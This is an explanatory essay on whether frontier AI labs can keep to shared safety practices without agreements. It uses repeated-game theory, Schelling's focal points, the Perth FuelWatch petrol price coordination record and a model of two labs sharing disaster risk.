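# Tacit coordination on safety practices among frontier AI labs

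## How rivals can keep to a common practice without agreeing

Tacit coordination occurs when parties act alike without having made an agreement, each because of what it expects the others to do. Economists have mostly studied it among firms that sell the same product, which can sometimes keep prices high for years without discussing them. The same reasoning applies to any practice that each firm could gain by dropping alone, but that all of them would rather keep than lose.

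Safety work at frontier AI labs may be a common practice that rivals keep to without an agreement. A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of general capability, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. When a lab tests a model for dangerous abilities, or holds it back until the tests finish, it spends money and loses time. A lab that skipped this work while its rivals kept it up could get to market ahead of them, and no contract between the labs forbids that. Can they still sustain a shared practice, meaning one that several of them follow and expect each other to keep following? *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when firms that care only about profit would slow AI research to a safe pace without government intervention. Its model includes a risk of disaster that the labs share. The older theory of tacit coordination already explains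 a good deal without including such a risk.

To share a safety practice without an agreement, labs have to arrive at the same one, and each then has to find it worth keeping. Solving one of these problems does not solve the other.

### Settling on the same practice

Suppose two people have to meet in New York City, but nobody has told them where or when, and they cannot reach each other beforehand. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) reports putting this puzzle to a few dozen people around New Haven, Connecticut. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. In another puzzle, players won if they named the same side of a coin, and 36 said heads while 6 said tails.

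An option like Grand Central is a focal point because it stands out enough that people who cannot talk expect each other to choose it, even if it isn't the best place to meet. Which option stands out depends on who the people are. Asked about the puzzle in *Thomas Schelling* (Steelman, 2005), Schelling explained that male and female students in 1950s New England mostly attended separate colleges, met in New York for dates and arrived by train at Grand Central. Students who get the puzzle now almost never give that answer.

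Uniqueness matters as much as prominence. On one of Schelling's maps, which had a single house and many crossroads, eleven people chose the house and so all met. The four who chose a crossroads each picked a different one.

Rivals find it harder than friends to coordinate without communicating, because each prefers a different outcome. Schelling's main example is poison gas, which neither side used in the Second World War, largely without a formal understanding. The armies could have observed other limits, such as using gas only against soldiers or only in defence. But a complete ban avoided the questions of how much, where and under what circumstances that any partial limit would have raised. Schelling concluded that tacit limits have to differ in kind from the alternatives, since a limit that is only a matter of degree gives neither side an obvious place to stop. Similarly, a bargainer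 who retreats from 60 per cent to 50 can hold firm there, but retreating to 49 suggests that more concessions will follow.

Schelling thought the same held for restrained competition in every field. If so, labs should find it easier to converge on "publish test results with every new model" than on "test enough", even if the second rule would do more for safety. Rivals can see whether a lab has published its results, but they can keep disagreeing about how much testing is enough.

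A focal point can also come from one party's remark. Schelling imagines two people on a plane, one of whom says idly that if they ever had to find each other down there, they should meet at the highest hill. The engine then fails and both parachute out. The other person heads for the hill, even though climbing hurts, because it is the only proposal either has heard. Similarly, the first lab to publish a safety policy may set the terms for its rivals without their agreeing to anything.

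All this is based on small, informal samples of people who mostly wanted the same thing, and on wars that Schelling interpreted afterwards. He claimed only that the analysis shows where to look for the terms of a tacit understanding, and it gives no probability that rivals will reach one.

### Why a lab would keep it

The table illustrates the incentive problem with invented figures for two labs and one safety practice. It shows what a lab earns in a period, in arbitrary units of profit.

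| | Rival keeps the practice | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab keeps the practice** | 10 | 2 |
| **Lab drops it** | 16 | 6 |

If the labs meet only once, each does better by dropping the practice whatever the other does: 16 beats 10, and 6 beats 2. Both drop it and earn 6, although both would have earned 10 by keeping it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which deviating pays even if the others keep to the practice. (A deviation is one party's departure from it.)

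Frontier AI labs release models again and again, so they are in a repeated game, in which the same parties face the same choice many times and can respond to what their rivals did earlier. How much this helps them keep to a common practice depends on how much they value future payoffs. The discount factor, written δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of one unit of payoff received one period later. At a discount factor of 0.9, a profit of 10 next period is worth 9 now. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission's competition department, relates the discount factor to the interest rate R by δ = 1/(1+R), so a discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to an interest rate of about 11 per cent per period.

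Now let each lab follow a trigger strategy: keep the practice until it sees a deviation, then drop it for good. A lab that keeps the practice forever earns

10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10/(1−δ).

A lab that deviates earns 16 once, and then 6 in every later period because its rival has dropped the practice too:

16 + 6δ + 6δ² + … = 16 + 6δ/(1−δ).

Keeping is at least as good when 10/(1−δ) ≥ 16 + 6δ/(1−δ). Multiplying through by (1−δ) gives 10 ≥ 16 − 10δ, and so

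δ ≥ (16−10)/(16−6) = 0.6.

The numerator is what a lab gains by deviating for one period. The denominator is the drop from the deviator's profit to the profit after the collapse. At a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the practice is worth 100 and deviating is worth 70. At 0.5, keeping it is worth 20 and deviating is worth 22, so the practice fails.

The threshold depends on the payoffs. It is one half in the base case of Ivaldi and colleagues, where two sellers share a market at a high price, one can take the whole market for a single period by undercutting the other, and a price war then eliminates all profit. It is 0.35 in *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), an experiment in which people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with an AI. Ivaldi and colleagues follow other economists in saying "tacit collusion", but note that "tacit coordination" would be the better legal term because the parties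 need not communicate.

According to Ivaldi and colleagues, the threat behind a trigger strategy works only if retaliation would hurt the deviator enough to deter it, and if retaliating would be in the other firms' own interest once the deviation has happened. Both conditions hold in the table, where a lab whose rival has dropped the practice earns 6 by dropping it too and only 2 by keeping it.

The second condition is less secure for safety practices than for prices. A firm that cuts its price in a price war loses only money, but a lab that stops testing its models may harm the public and itself, and its staff may refuse. Suppose a lab values safety so much that holding on alone is worth 8 to it. Its unconditional commitment does not deter the rival, which knows the lab will hold on and can collect 16 in every period.

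Retaliation can take other forms, though. Ivaldi and colleagues cite a competition case against shipping companies accused of chartering "fighting ships" to compete directly with one targeted firm. A lab might likewise punish a rival that deviates from a safety practice by drawing away its customers or staff or damaging its reputation, while keeping to the practice itself.

### Slow detection and the end of the contest

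So far a rival has noticed every deviation by the next period. The detection lag is the time between a deviation and the moment rivals can see it and respond. If it lasts k periods, the deviator earns 16 for k periods before its profit falls to 6, and the comparison becomes

10/(1−δ) ≥ 16(1−δᵏ)/(1−δ) + 6δᵏ/(1−δ).

Multiplying through by (1−δ) again leaves 10 ≥ 16 − 10δᵏ, or δᵏ ≥ 0.6. The discount factor therefore has to be at least 0.6 with a lag of one period (the original case), 0.775 with two periods, and 0.88 with four. Labs with a discount factor of 0.9 can keep to the practice with a lag of four periods but not five, since 0.9⁵ is 0.59. If nobody ever finds out, δᵏ goes to zero and repetition does not help.

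Ciarreta and Gutiérrez-Hita, in *Collusion sustainability with optimal punishments and detection lags*, studied markets in which firms choose how much to produce. They found that even the best-designed punishments fail to restore cooperation as the detection lag grows. Their result concerns output, so it applies to AI labs only by analogy, but it suggests that labs would do better to make their conduct visible sooner than to threaten harsher punishment.

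The other danger is that there may be no next period. Some people expect one lab to gain a lead so large that the contest ends. If the chance of that is 40 per cent in each period, a lab with a discount factor of 0.9 has to multiply that factor by the 60 per cent chance that the contest continues, which gives 0.54. The practice then fails, because it needs at least 0.6. With these payoffs, it can survive a chance of up to one third that the contest ends in each period. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also uses a chance of ending. Its game has a 20 per cent chance of stopping after each round from the fifth on, which stands in for a discount factor of 0.8.

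The calculation probably overstates how easily the labs can keep to the practice, because it assumes that the end of the contest is unrelated to whether they do. In a real race, a lab that cuts corners may be more likely to win. If that better chance of winning were worth another 10 to a deviator, its first-period profit would be 26, and the threshold would rise to (26−10)/(26−6) = 0.8.

Problems that are harmless alone can together break the practice. If the discount factor is 0.9, a two-period lag reduces the effective discount factor to 0.81, and a 20 per cent chance each period that the contest ends reduces it to 0.72. Either is still high enough to sustain the practice. Both together reduce it to 0.72², or about 0.52, which is too low.

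Ordinary impatience, then, is seldom the trouble. A threshold of 0.6 corresponds to an interest rate of 67 per cent per period, and few companies discount profits that steeply. What matters far more is what a lab's leaders believe about the future. Very patient people who think that the next model could settle everything will behave like impatient ones. (The number of firms, noisy signals and booms in demand move the threshold too.)

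### Many stable outcomes

A discount factor above the threshold makes it possible for the practice to last but does not guarantee that it will. If each lab expects the other to drop the practice at once, each does best to drop it at once too, however patient it is. As *Playing Against the Machine* points out, mutual defection is an equilibrium of every repeated prisoner's dilemma, meaning that no player gains by changing strategy while the others keep theirs.

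Many other equilibria lie in between. With the payoffs above and a discount factor of 0.9, the labs could settle into a pattern where one skips the practice every third period and the other never does. The favoured lab averages 12 a period and the other about 7.3. That is less than the 10 it would get if neither lab skipped, but more than the 6 that follows a collapse, so the disadvantaged lab accepts the pattern.

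According to what game theorists call the folk theorem, when people can observe and respond to each other's conduct over a long time, the fear of sliding into a worse relationship can sustain many different patterns of behaviour (Myerson 2009, *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*). Ivaldi and colleagues write that theory identifies the possible equilibria of an industry but does not predict which of them will emerge.

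Myerson uses Schelling's idea of a focal point to explain how players settle on one equilibrium. Anything in their shared history or surroundings that draws attention to one equilibrium can lead everyone to expect it, and it then becomes rational for everyone to play it. Repetition makes a range of practices sustainable, and a focal point determines which one the players adopt. A focal point outside that range doesn't help, because some player will profit by abandoning it.

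Labs can sometimes keep to a practice without any threat. If a lab that deviates alone earned 8 instead of the 16 in the table, perhaps because customers distrust it, each lab would do best to keep the practice when its rival keeps it (10 against 8) and to drop it when its rival drops it (6 against 2). This is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. A lab's only reason to drop the practice is fear that the other will. With these figures, it should keep the practice only if it thinks the rival is at least two-thirds likely to keep it.

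In a prisoner's dilemma, the labs need to detect deviations quickly and respond to them, whereas in a stag hunt they need reassurance that the others will keep to the practice, and a credible public statement may be enough.

Repetition also makes a prisoner's dilemma behave more like a stag hunt, because the future losses from cheating outweigh the gain. The further a lab's discount factor is above the threshold, the less confident it needs to be that its rival will cooperate. With the original payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, the trigger strategy beats dropping the practice at once if the lab thinks there is at least a 12 per cent chance that its rival is following the same strategy. At 0.65, barely above the threshold, the chance must be at least 74 per cent.

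In standard theory, the margin above the threshold makes no difference. In *The critical discount factor as a measure for cartel stability?*, Bruttel reports experiments with pairs of price-setting firms which suggest that it does. This may be because real players do not know what the other side intends, and a wide margin lets them be wrong about it more often.

### A first application to AI labs

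*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, was an early application of this kind of analysis to AI companies. All three listed OpenAI as their affiliation. In the paper, a company "cooperates" if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in responsible development and "defects" if it does not. Cooperating companies still compete in everything else. The worry is a race to the bottom, in which one company cuts safety work to move faster and its rivals fall behind, then cut theirs to catch up.

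In their model a company cooperates if that has the higher expected value, given the probability p that the other company cooperates. With the figures used here, it would compare 10p + 2(1−p) with 16p + 6(1−p). Askell and colleagues draw out five factors that favour cooperation:

- **High trust**: a higher p, the company's confidence that others will cooperate.
- **Shared upside**: more value in mutual cooperation, the 10 in the table.
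- **Low exposure**: less harm from cooperating alone, the 2.
- **Low advantage**: less to gain from exploiting others' cooperation, the 16.
- **Shared downside**: a worse result when everyone defects, the 6.

With the figures in the table, defecting has the higher expected value in a single round at every p, even if the company is certain that its rival will cooperate. Trust alone therefore can't make cooperation the better choice. For that, the payoffs have to change or the game has to repeat.

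Three of the factors also matter in the repeated game. The threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.4 if the 10 rises to 12, to 0.43 if the 16 falls to 13, and to 0.5 if the 6 falls to 4. The last change shows that a worse collapse makes the practice easier to sustain, but only while the figure stays above 2. Below that, a lab would rather keep to the practice alone than retaliate. Exposure doesn't affect the threshold, but it does affect how much confidence a lab needs before it risks cooperating.

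OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a companion piece, illustrates the factors with examples from other industries. A maker of USB connectors gains little by departing from the standard, because the product would not fit most devices. Electronics firms had to stop using lead solder to sell in the European Union, so a firm that kept using lead elsewhere did little harm to those that switched. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body that inspects plants.

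These examples are less reassuring than they seem. The solder rule was a law. INPO has an agreement with the government's nuclear regulator, which can impose real sanctions, and Askell and colleagues suggest that this may be why it has done better than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme. Only the USB connector has lasted without an authority to enforce it, because a manufacturer that deviates alone hurts itself, as in a stag hunt. It is far from obvious that a lab that skimps on safety tests would hurt itself in the same way.

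An early objection to the paper was that it modelled a single round, although the same companies would interact repeatedly, and that it left transparency off its list of factors. According to the objection, a repeated game is no better than a single round if companies never learn what their rivals did, so the ability to check on rivals should be a sixth factor.

This objection is only partly fair. Askell and colleagues say that a real race would involve many interactions, that retaliation makes repeated problems easier to solve, and that modelling a single round probably makes their picture too gloomy. They also discuss transparency as a source of trust, and note the opposite danger that very rapid progress could make AI development "more like a one-shot game". But the objection is right that their inequality has no term for patience or for the detection lag. A company can use it to see which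 way each factor pushes, but not to judge whether a four-month delay in discovering a deviation is tolerable.

They also concede that cooperation comes in degrees and that rivals may be unable to tell whether a company has done its part. A company can also defect unintentionally, by failing to foresee the consequences of too little safety work. The numbers above share this limit, since a trigger strategy requires a line that everyone can see a company cross.

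### Telling coordination from its lookalikes

A practice shared by several labs is weak evidence of tacit coordination. Each lab may find the practice worthwhile for its own reasons, just as most firms lock their doors at night. The labs may all be responding to the same outside cause, such as a law or a large customer's demand. They may be coordinating tacitly, or they may have a secret agreement. Three tests help to separate these explanations.

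| Explanation | Would a lab keep the practice if rivals dropped it? | Do its moves follow theirs? | Do deviations draw a response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's own interest | Yes | No, except when it learns from them | No |
| A common outside cause | Yes, while the cause lasts | No; all move when the cause appears | From the authority or customer, if from anyone |
| Tacit coordination | No, or not for long | Yes | Yes, from rivals |
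| Agreement | No, or not for long | Not necessarily; they can set a date | Yes, perhaps on terms fixed in advance |

The most informative thing to know about a lab is whether it would keep the practice if its rivals dropped it, but this is also the hardest to observe. Usually no rival has dropped it, so the only evidence is what the lab says it would do, which it can easily say whether or not it is true. How the lab behaves after a competitor actually drops the practice is much better evidence. Even then, the lab may keep the practice for a while out of habit or because it hopes the competitor will resume it.

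The order in which labs adopt a practice is easier to check, because announcements have dates, but it is also easier to misread. A lab that adopts a rival's practice three months later may be coordinating, or it may just have noticed a good idea. In the second case, it is acting out of self-interest and would have no reason to stop if the rival did.

When a trigger strategy works perfectly, no lab deviates and none retaliates, so the threat that sustains the practice is never carried out. A record with no deviations or retaliation is therefore as consistent with self-interest as with successful coordination. The informative cases are those in which a lab abandoned the practice and its rivals could see it. If the rivals did nothing, the practice probably didn't depend on a threat of retaliation, though it may still have been a stag hunt in which the lab that deviated was the main loser.

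None of the tests reliably separates tacit coordination from agreement, because both can produce the same conduct for the same reasons. Telling them apart requires evidence of what the parties said to each other. The distinction matters in antitrust law because conscious parallelism, the term for rivals knowingly acting alike without an agreement, is not by itself illegal in the United States.

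## Petrol stations in Perth: how rivals came to move together

Since January 2001, petrol stations in Perth, Western Australia, have had to send the state government their next day's prices by 2 pm. The scheme, FuelWatch, publishes the prices at 2:30 pm, and each station must charge its submitted price for 24 hours from 6 am the next day. The government wanted to help drivers find cheap petrol, but FuelWatch also showed every seller what its rivals charged. It gave economists an unusually full record of how competitors learn to coordinate.

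Byrne and de Roos (2019), in *Learning to Coordinate*, studied 1.6 million of these prices, covering 687 stations from 2001 to the start of 2015. Four companies ran about two-thirds of the stations in the later years: BP (22 per cent), Caltex (16), and the supermarket chains Coles (16) and Woolworths (14). Stations set their prices simultaneously, once a day, and could respond to a rival's change the next day, so the market resembled the textbook repeated game more closely than most real markets do.

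Perth's petrol prices moved in cycles. They jumped by about 11 Australian cents a litre, then fell a little each day until sellers had almost no margin left and one of them raised its price again. Every seller wants the jump to happen, but none wants to go first, because the first to raise its price loses customers to those that have not. Byrne and de Roos cite an earlier estimate that a station charging 1 per cent more sells roughly 20 per cent less.

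### BP goes first

BP usually raised prices first. The price cycle collapsed three times between 2004 and 2009: when Coles entered the market, after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita, and during the oil price shock of 2008–09. BP restarted it each time. In April 2009 it did so by raising prices at all its stations on Wednesdays, and its rivals soon began raising theirs on Thursdays.

That lasted four months. In August Caltex began waiting until Friday to raise its prices, and the others copied it, except BP. BP kept raising its prices on Wednesdays, which made its petrol 10 to 15 per cent more expensive than its rivals' for two days each week. At the end of November it moved to Fridays too. With no company going first, the cycle was unstable until February 2010.

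The repair began in March 2010, when BP skipped its usual Wednesday price jump and raised prices at 38 stations on Thursday instead. The next week Caltex, Woolworths and Coles all jumped on Thursday, and BP went back to leading on Wednesday, but at only some of its stations. Caltex made 20 per cent of its jumps on Thursdays in January, 44 per cent in March and 92 per cent in June.

From then on BP could lead price rises at little cost. By January 2011 only 12 to 16 of its stations raised prices early, and it began to rotate them so that none became known as expensive. Rivals could also see from BP's prices how much to raise their own. The typical Thursday price at Caltex exactly matched the typical Wednesday price at BP's leading stations in 99 per cent of weeks. Coles matched it in 96 per cent of weeks and Woolworths in 90 per cent.

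BP also tested whether its rivals still needed a lead. About ten weeks after the March signal, it again skipped Wednesday and raised prices at 40 stations on Thursday. Caltex joined in, but Coles and Woolworths waited until Friday, so BP resumed leading the following week. In the next two tests, both supermarket chains raised prices on Thursday without a lead. BP ran three more tests in 2012 and stopped leading for good that August, but the Thursday price jumps continued.

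The daily cuts became regular in much the same way. BP tried cutting by exactly 2 cents a day from April to June 2009, stopped, and started again in March 2010. A month later, 55 to 68 per cent of each big company's stations were cutting by exactly 2 cents. By January 2012 the share was 67 per cent at Caltex and about 90 per cent at the other three. Six such cuts lower the price by 12 cents between one Thursday jump and the next, whatever petrol costs wholesale. Sellers therefore stopped undercutting each other down to cost, and anything they added to the Thursday price also raised the price on every other day.

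In the older economics of price leadership, the leader loses sales to its followers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reviews that work and finds the same pattern among language models that set prices. Byrne and de Roos suggest that BP led despite this because it had the most stations, which made its signals easy to notice, and because it owned the only refinery near Perth and may have known more about everyone's costs. The largest seller also gains most when the whole market's margin rises, whereas a small firm would have lost about as much by going first and gained less.

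### What it cost drivers

The average margin was 4.85 cents a litre before March 2010 and 10.01 cents afterwards. Margins were rising across Australia, though, so coordination in Perth cannot account for the whole increase. Byrne and de Roos compare Perth with other Australian cities from 2009 on and find an extra rise of 3.49 cents, or 64 per cent. Starting the comparison in 2003 cuts the estimate to 1 cent, or 19 per cent. On a 60-litre tank, that is between 60 cents and about two dollars. The larger estimate may well be too high because its short baseline includes the price war.

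After BP stopped leading, the Thursday margin kept growing, from about 16 cents in August 2012 to 19 cents in January 2015. A station that overshot the typical Thursday price by 2 cents tended to cut by 4 cents on Friday, which brought it back in line with its rivals. Trying a slightly higher price therefore cost a seller little. Stations overshot three times as often as they undershot, and rivals could then settle on the higher price.

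Byrne and de Roos cannot rule out that the companies talked on the phone, but the record looks more like learning than like carrying out a plan. If the companies had agreed on the day, Coles and Woolworths would probably not have missed BP's first test. Economists had long doubted that firms could coordinate like this without an explicit agreement. In slides from 2016, Byrne and de Roos quote *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), in which Green and Porter thought it natural to assume that a scheme as complex as the one in their model began with such an agreement.

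The Perth scheme probably worked because it was simple. Byrne and de Roos find it revealing that BP chose such simple rules when everyone could already see every price. A simple rule is easy to test and easy for rivals to recognise, and any departure from it is obvious at once. Schelling's remark about limits that differ in kind applies here, since "Thursday" is a better rule than "when margins get too thin".

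Raising prices on the same day mattered more than which day it was. The weekly price jump moved from Thursday to Tuesday in June 2015, according to *Consumer Protection WA's Perth weekly petrol price cycle disrupted* (2020), a notice from the agency that runs FuelWatch. In early 2020 the big companies began raising prices on different days, and the average Tuesday rise shrank from 14 cents to 10 and then to about 7 over three weeks. The jump now comes on Wednesdays.

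The weekly cycle has also survived a severe shock. When war in the Middle East pushed up oil prices from late February 2026, price cycles mostly stopped in Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane and Adelaide, according to the ACCC, Australia's competition regulator. Perth had five consecutive cycles of exactly seven days from 5 May. In the shocks of 2005 and 2008–09, Perth's cycle had collapsed while those in the other cities survived. This change is what one would expect if the simple rules made the difference, but it is too little evidence to prove that they did.

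### How many firms are too many

Ivaldi and colleagues' base case, in which two sellers need a discount factor of at least one half, extends easily to more sellers. Suppose n identical firms share a total profit of π in each period. A firm that keeps to the high price earns π/n every period. If it undercuts the others slightly, it takes the whole of π once, and a price war then wipes out all later profit. Keeping to the price is worthwhile if

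(π/n) × 1/(1−δ) ≥ π, and so δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threshold is 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three, 0.75 for four and 0.8 for five. Each extra firm leaves the others with a smaller share to protect and more to gain by cheating.

This condition hardly mattered in Perth. Firms there could respond within a day, and at an interest rate of 10 per cent a year the daily discount factor is about 0.9997, which is high enough to meet the condition even with more than 3,000 identical firms. If the number of firms made coordination hard in Perth, it was because more of them had to reach the same understanding, not because they were impatient.

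Frontier labs respond more slowly. If it took rivals four months to notice and answer a deviation, the same interest rate would give a discount factor of 0.97 per period, which is still enough for about 30 firms. Now add a 20 per cent chance in each period that the contest ends. The discount factor falls to about 0.77, enough for four firms but not for five. (The formula assumes that a deviator captures the entire market, which a lab that skipped some tests would not, so the real limit may be higher.)

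Differences in firm size complicate this. Ivaldi and colleagues show that a firm with a market share of s needs a discount factor of at least 1 − s to keep coordinating, so a firm with a tenth of the market needs 0.9. The smallest firm is therefore the most likely to break away. In Perth, the independent chain Gull adopted the 2-cent cuts more slowly than the big four, and Byrne and de Roos think this may be because it had more to gain by undercutting. But they also argue that inequality helped the market coordinate by giving it an obvious leader. So a dominant firm can help start a practice even if a small rival is then tempted to break it.

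Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, tested in the laboratory how the number of firms in a market affects collusion. Participants played firms in markets of two, three, four or five. Each firm chose how much to produce, and higher total output lowered the price for all. The benchmark was the Nash level, at which each firm produces the amount that earns it most given what the others produce. Firms that collude produce less than that to keep the price up. Huck and colleagues found some collusion in markets of two. In markets of three, firms tended to produce at the Nash level. In markets of four or five, they never colluded and typically produced at least that much.

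More time might not have led the larger groups to collude. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran markets for 1,200 periods and found that pairs became increasingly collusive. None of the four-firm markets became permanently collusive, and their average output stayed above the Nash level throughout.

Fonseca and Normann (2012) ran experimental price-setting markets, some of which let participants exchange messages. Communication raised profits whatever the number of firms. It helped most in medium-sized groups, because pairs often colluded without it and large groups struggled to collude even when they could talk. Participants also kept colluding after the experimenters cut off the messages.

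As far as anyone knows, Perth's big four petrol retailers exchanged no messages, but they had a leader and hundreds of rounds of practice. Participants in four-firm laboratory markets also had many rounds, but none of their firms was larger than the rest. The experiments are therefore a reason to doubt that four or five equal AI labs would settle on a costly practice without help, but they are weaker evidence about a group in which one lab goes first and explains why.

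### When bad luck looks like cheating

Because of FuelWatch, Perth's sellers could tell whether a rival had undercut them, which is hard in most other markets. In Green and Porter's model, firms choose their output secretly and see only the market price. If the price is low, they can't tell whether a rival has raised its output or demand is weak. They can still collude by setting a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all compete for a set time and then resume colluding.

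Oddly, price wars break out even though nobody has cheated. Every firm knows that the low price was bad luck, because cheating isn't profitable in equilibrium. But they still have to cut prices, because cheating would become profitable if they didn't respond to low prices.

The example of the two labs from the previous section shows how large this loss can be. Each lab earns 10 while both keep the practice and 6 after it collapses, a lone deviator earns 16, and the discount factor is 0.9. Suppose that a real deviation triggers an alarm half the time, and that bad luck triggers a false alarm in 10 per cent of periods. To deter cheating, the labs have to abandon the practice for at least 11 periods after every alarm. Keeping the practice is then worth about 85 to each lab, compared with 100 if each could observe the other's conduct perfectly. If false alarms come in 20 per cent of periods,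 no punishment is long enough to deter cheating, and the practice can't survive.

For labs, a false alarm might be a harmful incident involving a model that its developer had tested carefully. Rivals who saw only the incident could easily conclude that the developer had cut corners.

Perth had a price war without any such confusion, since everyone could see what Caltex was doing in August 2009. The retailers disagreed about who should go first and how long the leader should stay exposed. Melbourne's retailers, who shared their prices through a private platform, needed about five years and repeated price wars to settle on a stable arrangement, Byrne told a workshop that UNSW BusinessThink reported on. *Negotiating Coordination*, a study of hourly petrol prices over a five-year transition, concludes that such wars serve as punishment and also give firms information that helps them choose among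 the possible arrangements. The transition ended with margins 30 per cent higher and a federal antitrust case.

A breakdown, then, need not mean that coordination has failed. It may be a stage in bargaining over who bears the cost.

### Why good times are dangerous

Rotemberg and Saloner argued in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (1986) that firms are most tempted to undercut their rivals when demand is high, though one might expect the opposite. A firm that cuts its price during a boom captures an unusually large market, while the punishment comes later, when demand is back to normal.

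With the two labs' figures, a lab that deviates normally gains 6 at once and loses 4 in every later period, a loss worth 36 today at a discount factor of 0.9. Cheating would become worthwhile only if a boom made the current period six times as valuable as usual. But a 20 per cent chance each period that the contest ends lowers the effective discount factor to 0.72 and the future loss to about 10. A release worth 1.8 times the usual amount would then break the practice.

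Firms in Rotemberg and Saloner's model anticipate this and sustain collusion by settling for a lower price during the boom, which leaves less to gain by undercutting. *The Competitiveness of On-Line vis-a-vis Conventional Retailing* considers whether the same logic explains why bookshops discount bestsellers, but finds this unlikely because shops can see each other's prices and easily change their own. Rivals can therefore respond to a price cut before the boom ends, so the boom adds little to the gain from undercutting.

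Applied to safety work, the model implies that testing could be weakest where the public needs it most, without any lab deviating from the others. For example, labs that usually test a new AI system for six weeks might all settle for two weeks on the system they expect to matter most.

Fast growth makes the practice easier to keep if every release is worth more than the last, because a lab that deviates then puts more of its future gains at risk. The practice is harder to keep when a release looks like a peak, or like the last one that will count. Ivaldi and colleagues also list innovation among the things that make collusion harder, and a lab that expects its next model to leave rivals behind has little reason to fear their retaliation.

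### From petrol to safety practices

A petrol price is a single number that anyone can check every day. A safety practice has many parts: which dangers a lab tests for, how hard its testers try, who reviews the results, and what result would stop a release. Rivals can see some of these and have to guess at the rest. The parts most like a Thursday jump are those that answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a lab published a test report with its model. But a lab could keep publishing reports while quietly cutting back the work behind them.

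Perth's petrol sellers also interacted far more often than AI labs do. They went through roughly 170 weekly rounds between April 2009 and August 2012, while a lab that released four models a year would need more than 40 years for as many. BP could try a new pattern at a few dozen stations for one week and drop it the next. A lab that delays its best model to see whether rivals will follow risks far more and may wait months to find out.

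Labs do have one large advantage over BP, which had to show what it wanted through its prices and needed more than three years to do it. A lab can publish a policy, give its reasons and say what would lead it to change the policy. (Competition law limits what rivals may say to each other, which a later section covers.) If Fonseca and Normann's results carry over to labs, this advantage matters most in a group of about four firms, which can often coordinate if they talk but seldom do otherwise.

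Perth's petrol stations and AI labs differ most in who gains from coordination. The stations' coordination took money from drivers, so drivers had good reason to reward a station that undercut the others, and the regulator wanted the coordination to end. A safety practice may instead protect the public, and outsiders who value it can help sustain it by watching for labs that deviate and penalising them. FuelWatch made prices visible to drivers, but it also made coordination easier for sellers, which its designers had not intended. A public register of the tests each lab had run on each model could make coordination on safety easier in the same way, which would be welcome.

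But that depends on what the practice does. If labs tacitly coordinated on releasing models later but did no extra testing, customers would wait longer and be no safer, which would be much like paying an extra 3 cents a litre.

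## A model of two labs that share the risk of disaster

An AI lab may have to fear its rival's accidents as well as the lost sales that worried petrol stations in Perth. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two labs whose businesses both end if either one's AI causes a catastrophe. This gives each lab a reason to hold back that the petrol stations did not have. Whether the labs do so depends mainly on how dangerous it is to race, and over a middle range of danger they could settle into either racing or restraint.

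### Speed, safety and profit

At every moment, each lab chooses a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability, written A₁ or A₂, is the running total of its past speeds, so it never falls. The safety threshold, X, is the level of capability that alignment research and public institutions can handle. It advances at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the labs do. Labs that are pacing move along the threshold at speed g.

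No disaster can occur while both labs are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable lab is above it, a disaster can occur at any time, and it would permanently end both labs' profits. The hazard, λ, is the rate at which disasters occur, and it may rise with the leader's distance above the threshold. The trailing lab adds no risk, however fast it moves.

Until then, lab i with rival j earns profit at the rate

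exp(αA_i − βA_j), with α > β > 0.

Suppose α is 2 and β is 1. An extra unit of capability multiplies a lab's own profit by 7.4 and its rival's by 0.37. If both labs gain a unit, each lab's profit grows by a factor of 2.7. Development costs nothing, and the labs discount future profit at a rate r, which must exceed α − β because otherwise the value of racing forever could be infinite.

Each lab immediately sees its rival's capability. Fudenberg and Koh begin with Markov perfect equilibria, in which a lab's speed depends only on the current positions of the two labs and the threshold. Labs in these equilibria do not punish past conduct, so any restraint has to come from the danger itself.

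### Where racing stops paying

Put both labs exactly on the threshold. If they pace forever, their profits grow at the rate g(α − β) without risk. For each unit of profit they earn at the start, this is worth

P = 1/(r − g(α − β)).

If they race forever at a constant hazard λ, they get faster growth and a risk of losing everything:

R = 1/(r − (α − β) + λ).

Racing adds (1 − g)(α − β) to growth and λ to the risk, so both labs are better off if they both race when λ is below (1 − g)(α − β). Pacing can't last below this lower cutoff, because a lab that races can secure at least R whatever its rival does. The rival can't overtake a racing lab and so can't add to the danger, and it reduces that lab's profits most by racing too.

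The upper cutoff concerns a lab that is slightly ahead, on the threshold, with a rival that will race no matter what. If the leader slows down to speed g, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α but avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. The rival's progress harms the leader equally either way, so β does not affect its choice. The leader is better off slowing down if λ is above (1 − g)α, so above this cutoff a plan to race in every position is no longer an equilibrium.

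With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Pacing is worth 0.400 at every hazard.

| Hazard | Value of both racing | Value of both pacing | Which plans are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.400 | Racing only |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.400 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | Pacing only |

(If the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, the cutoffs apply to what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same.)

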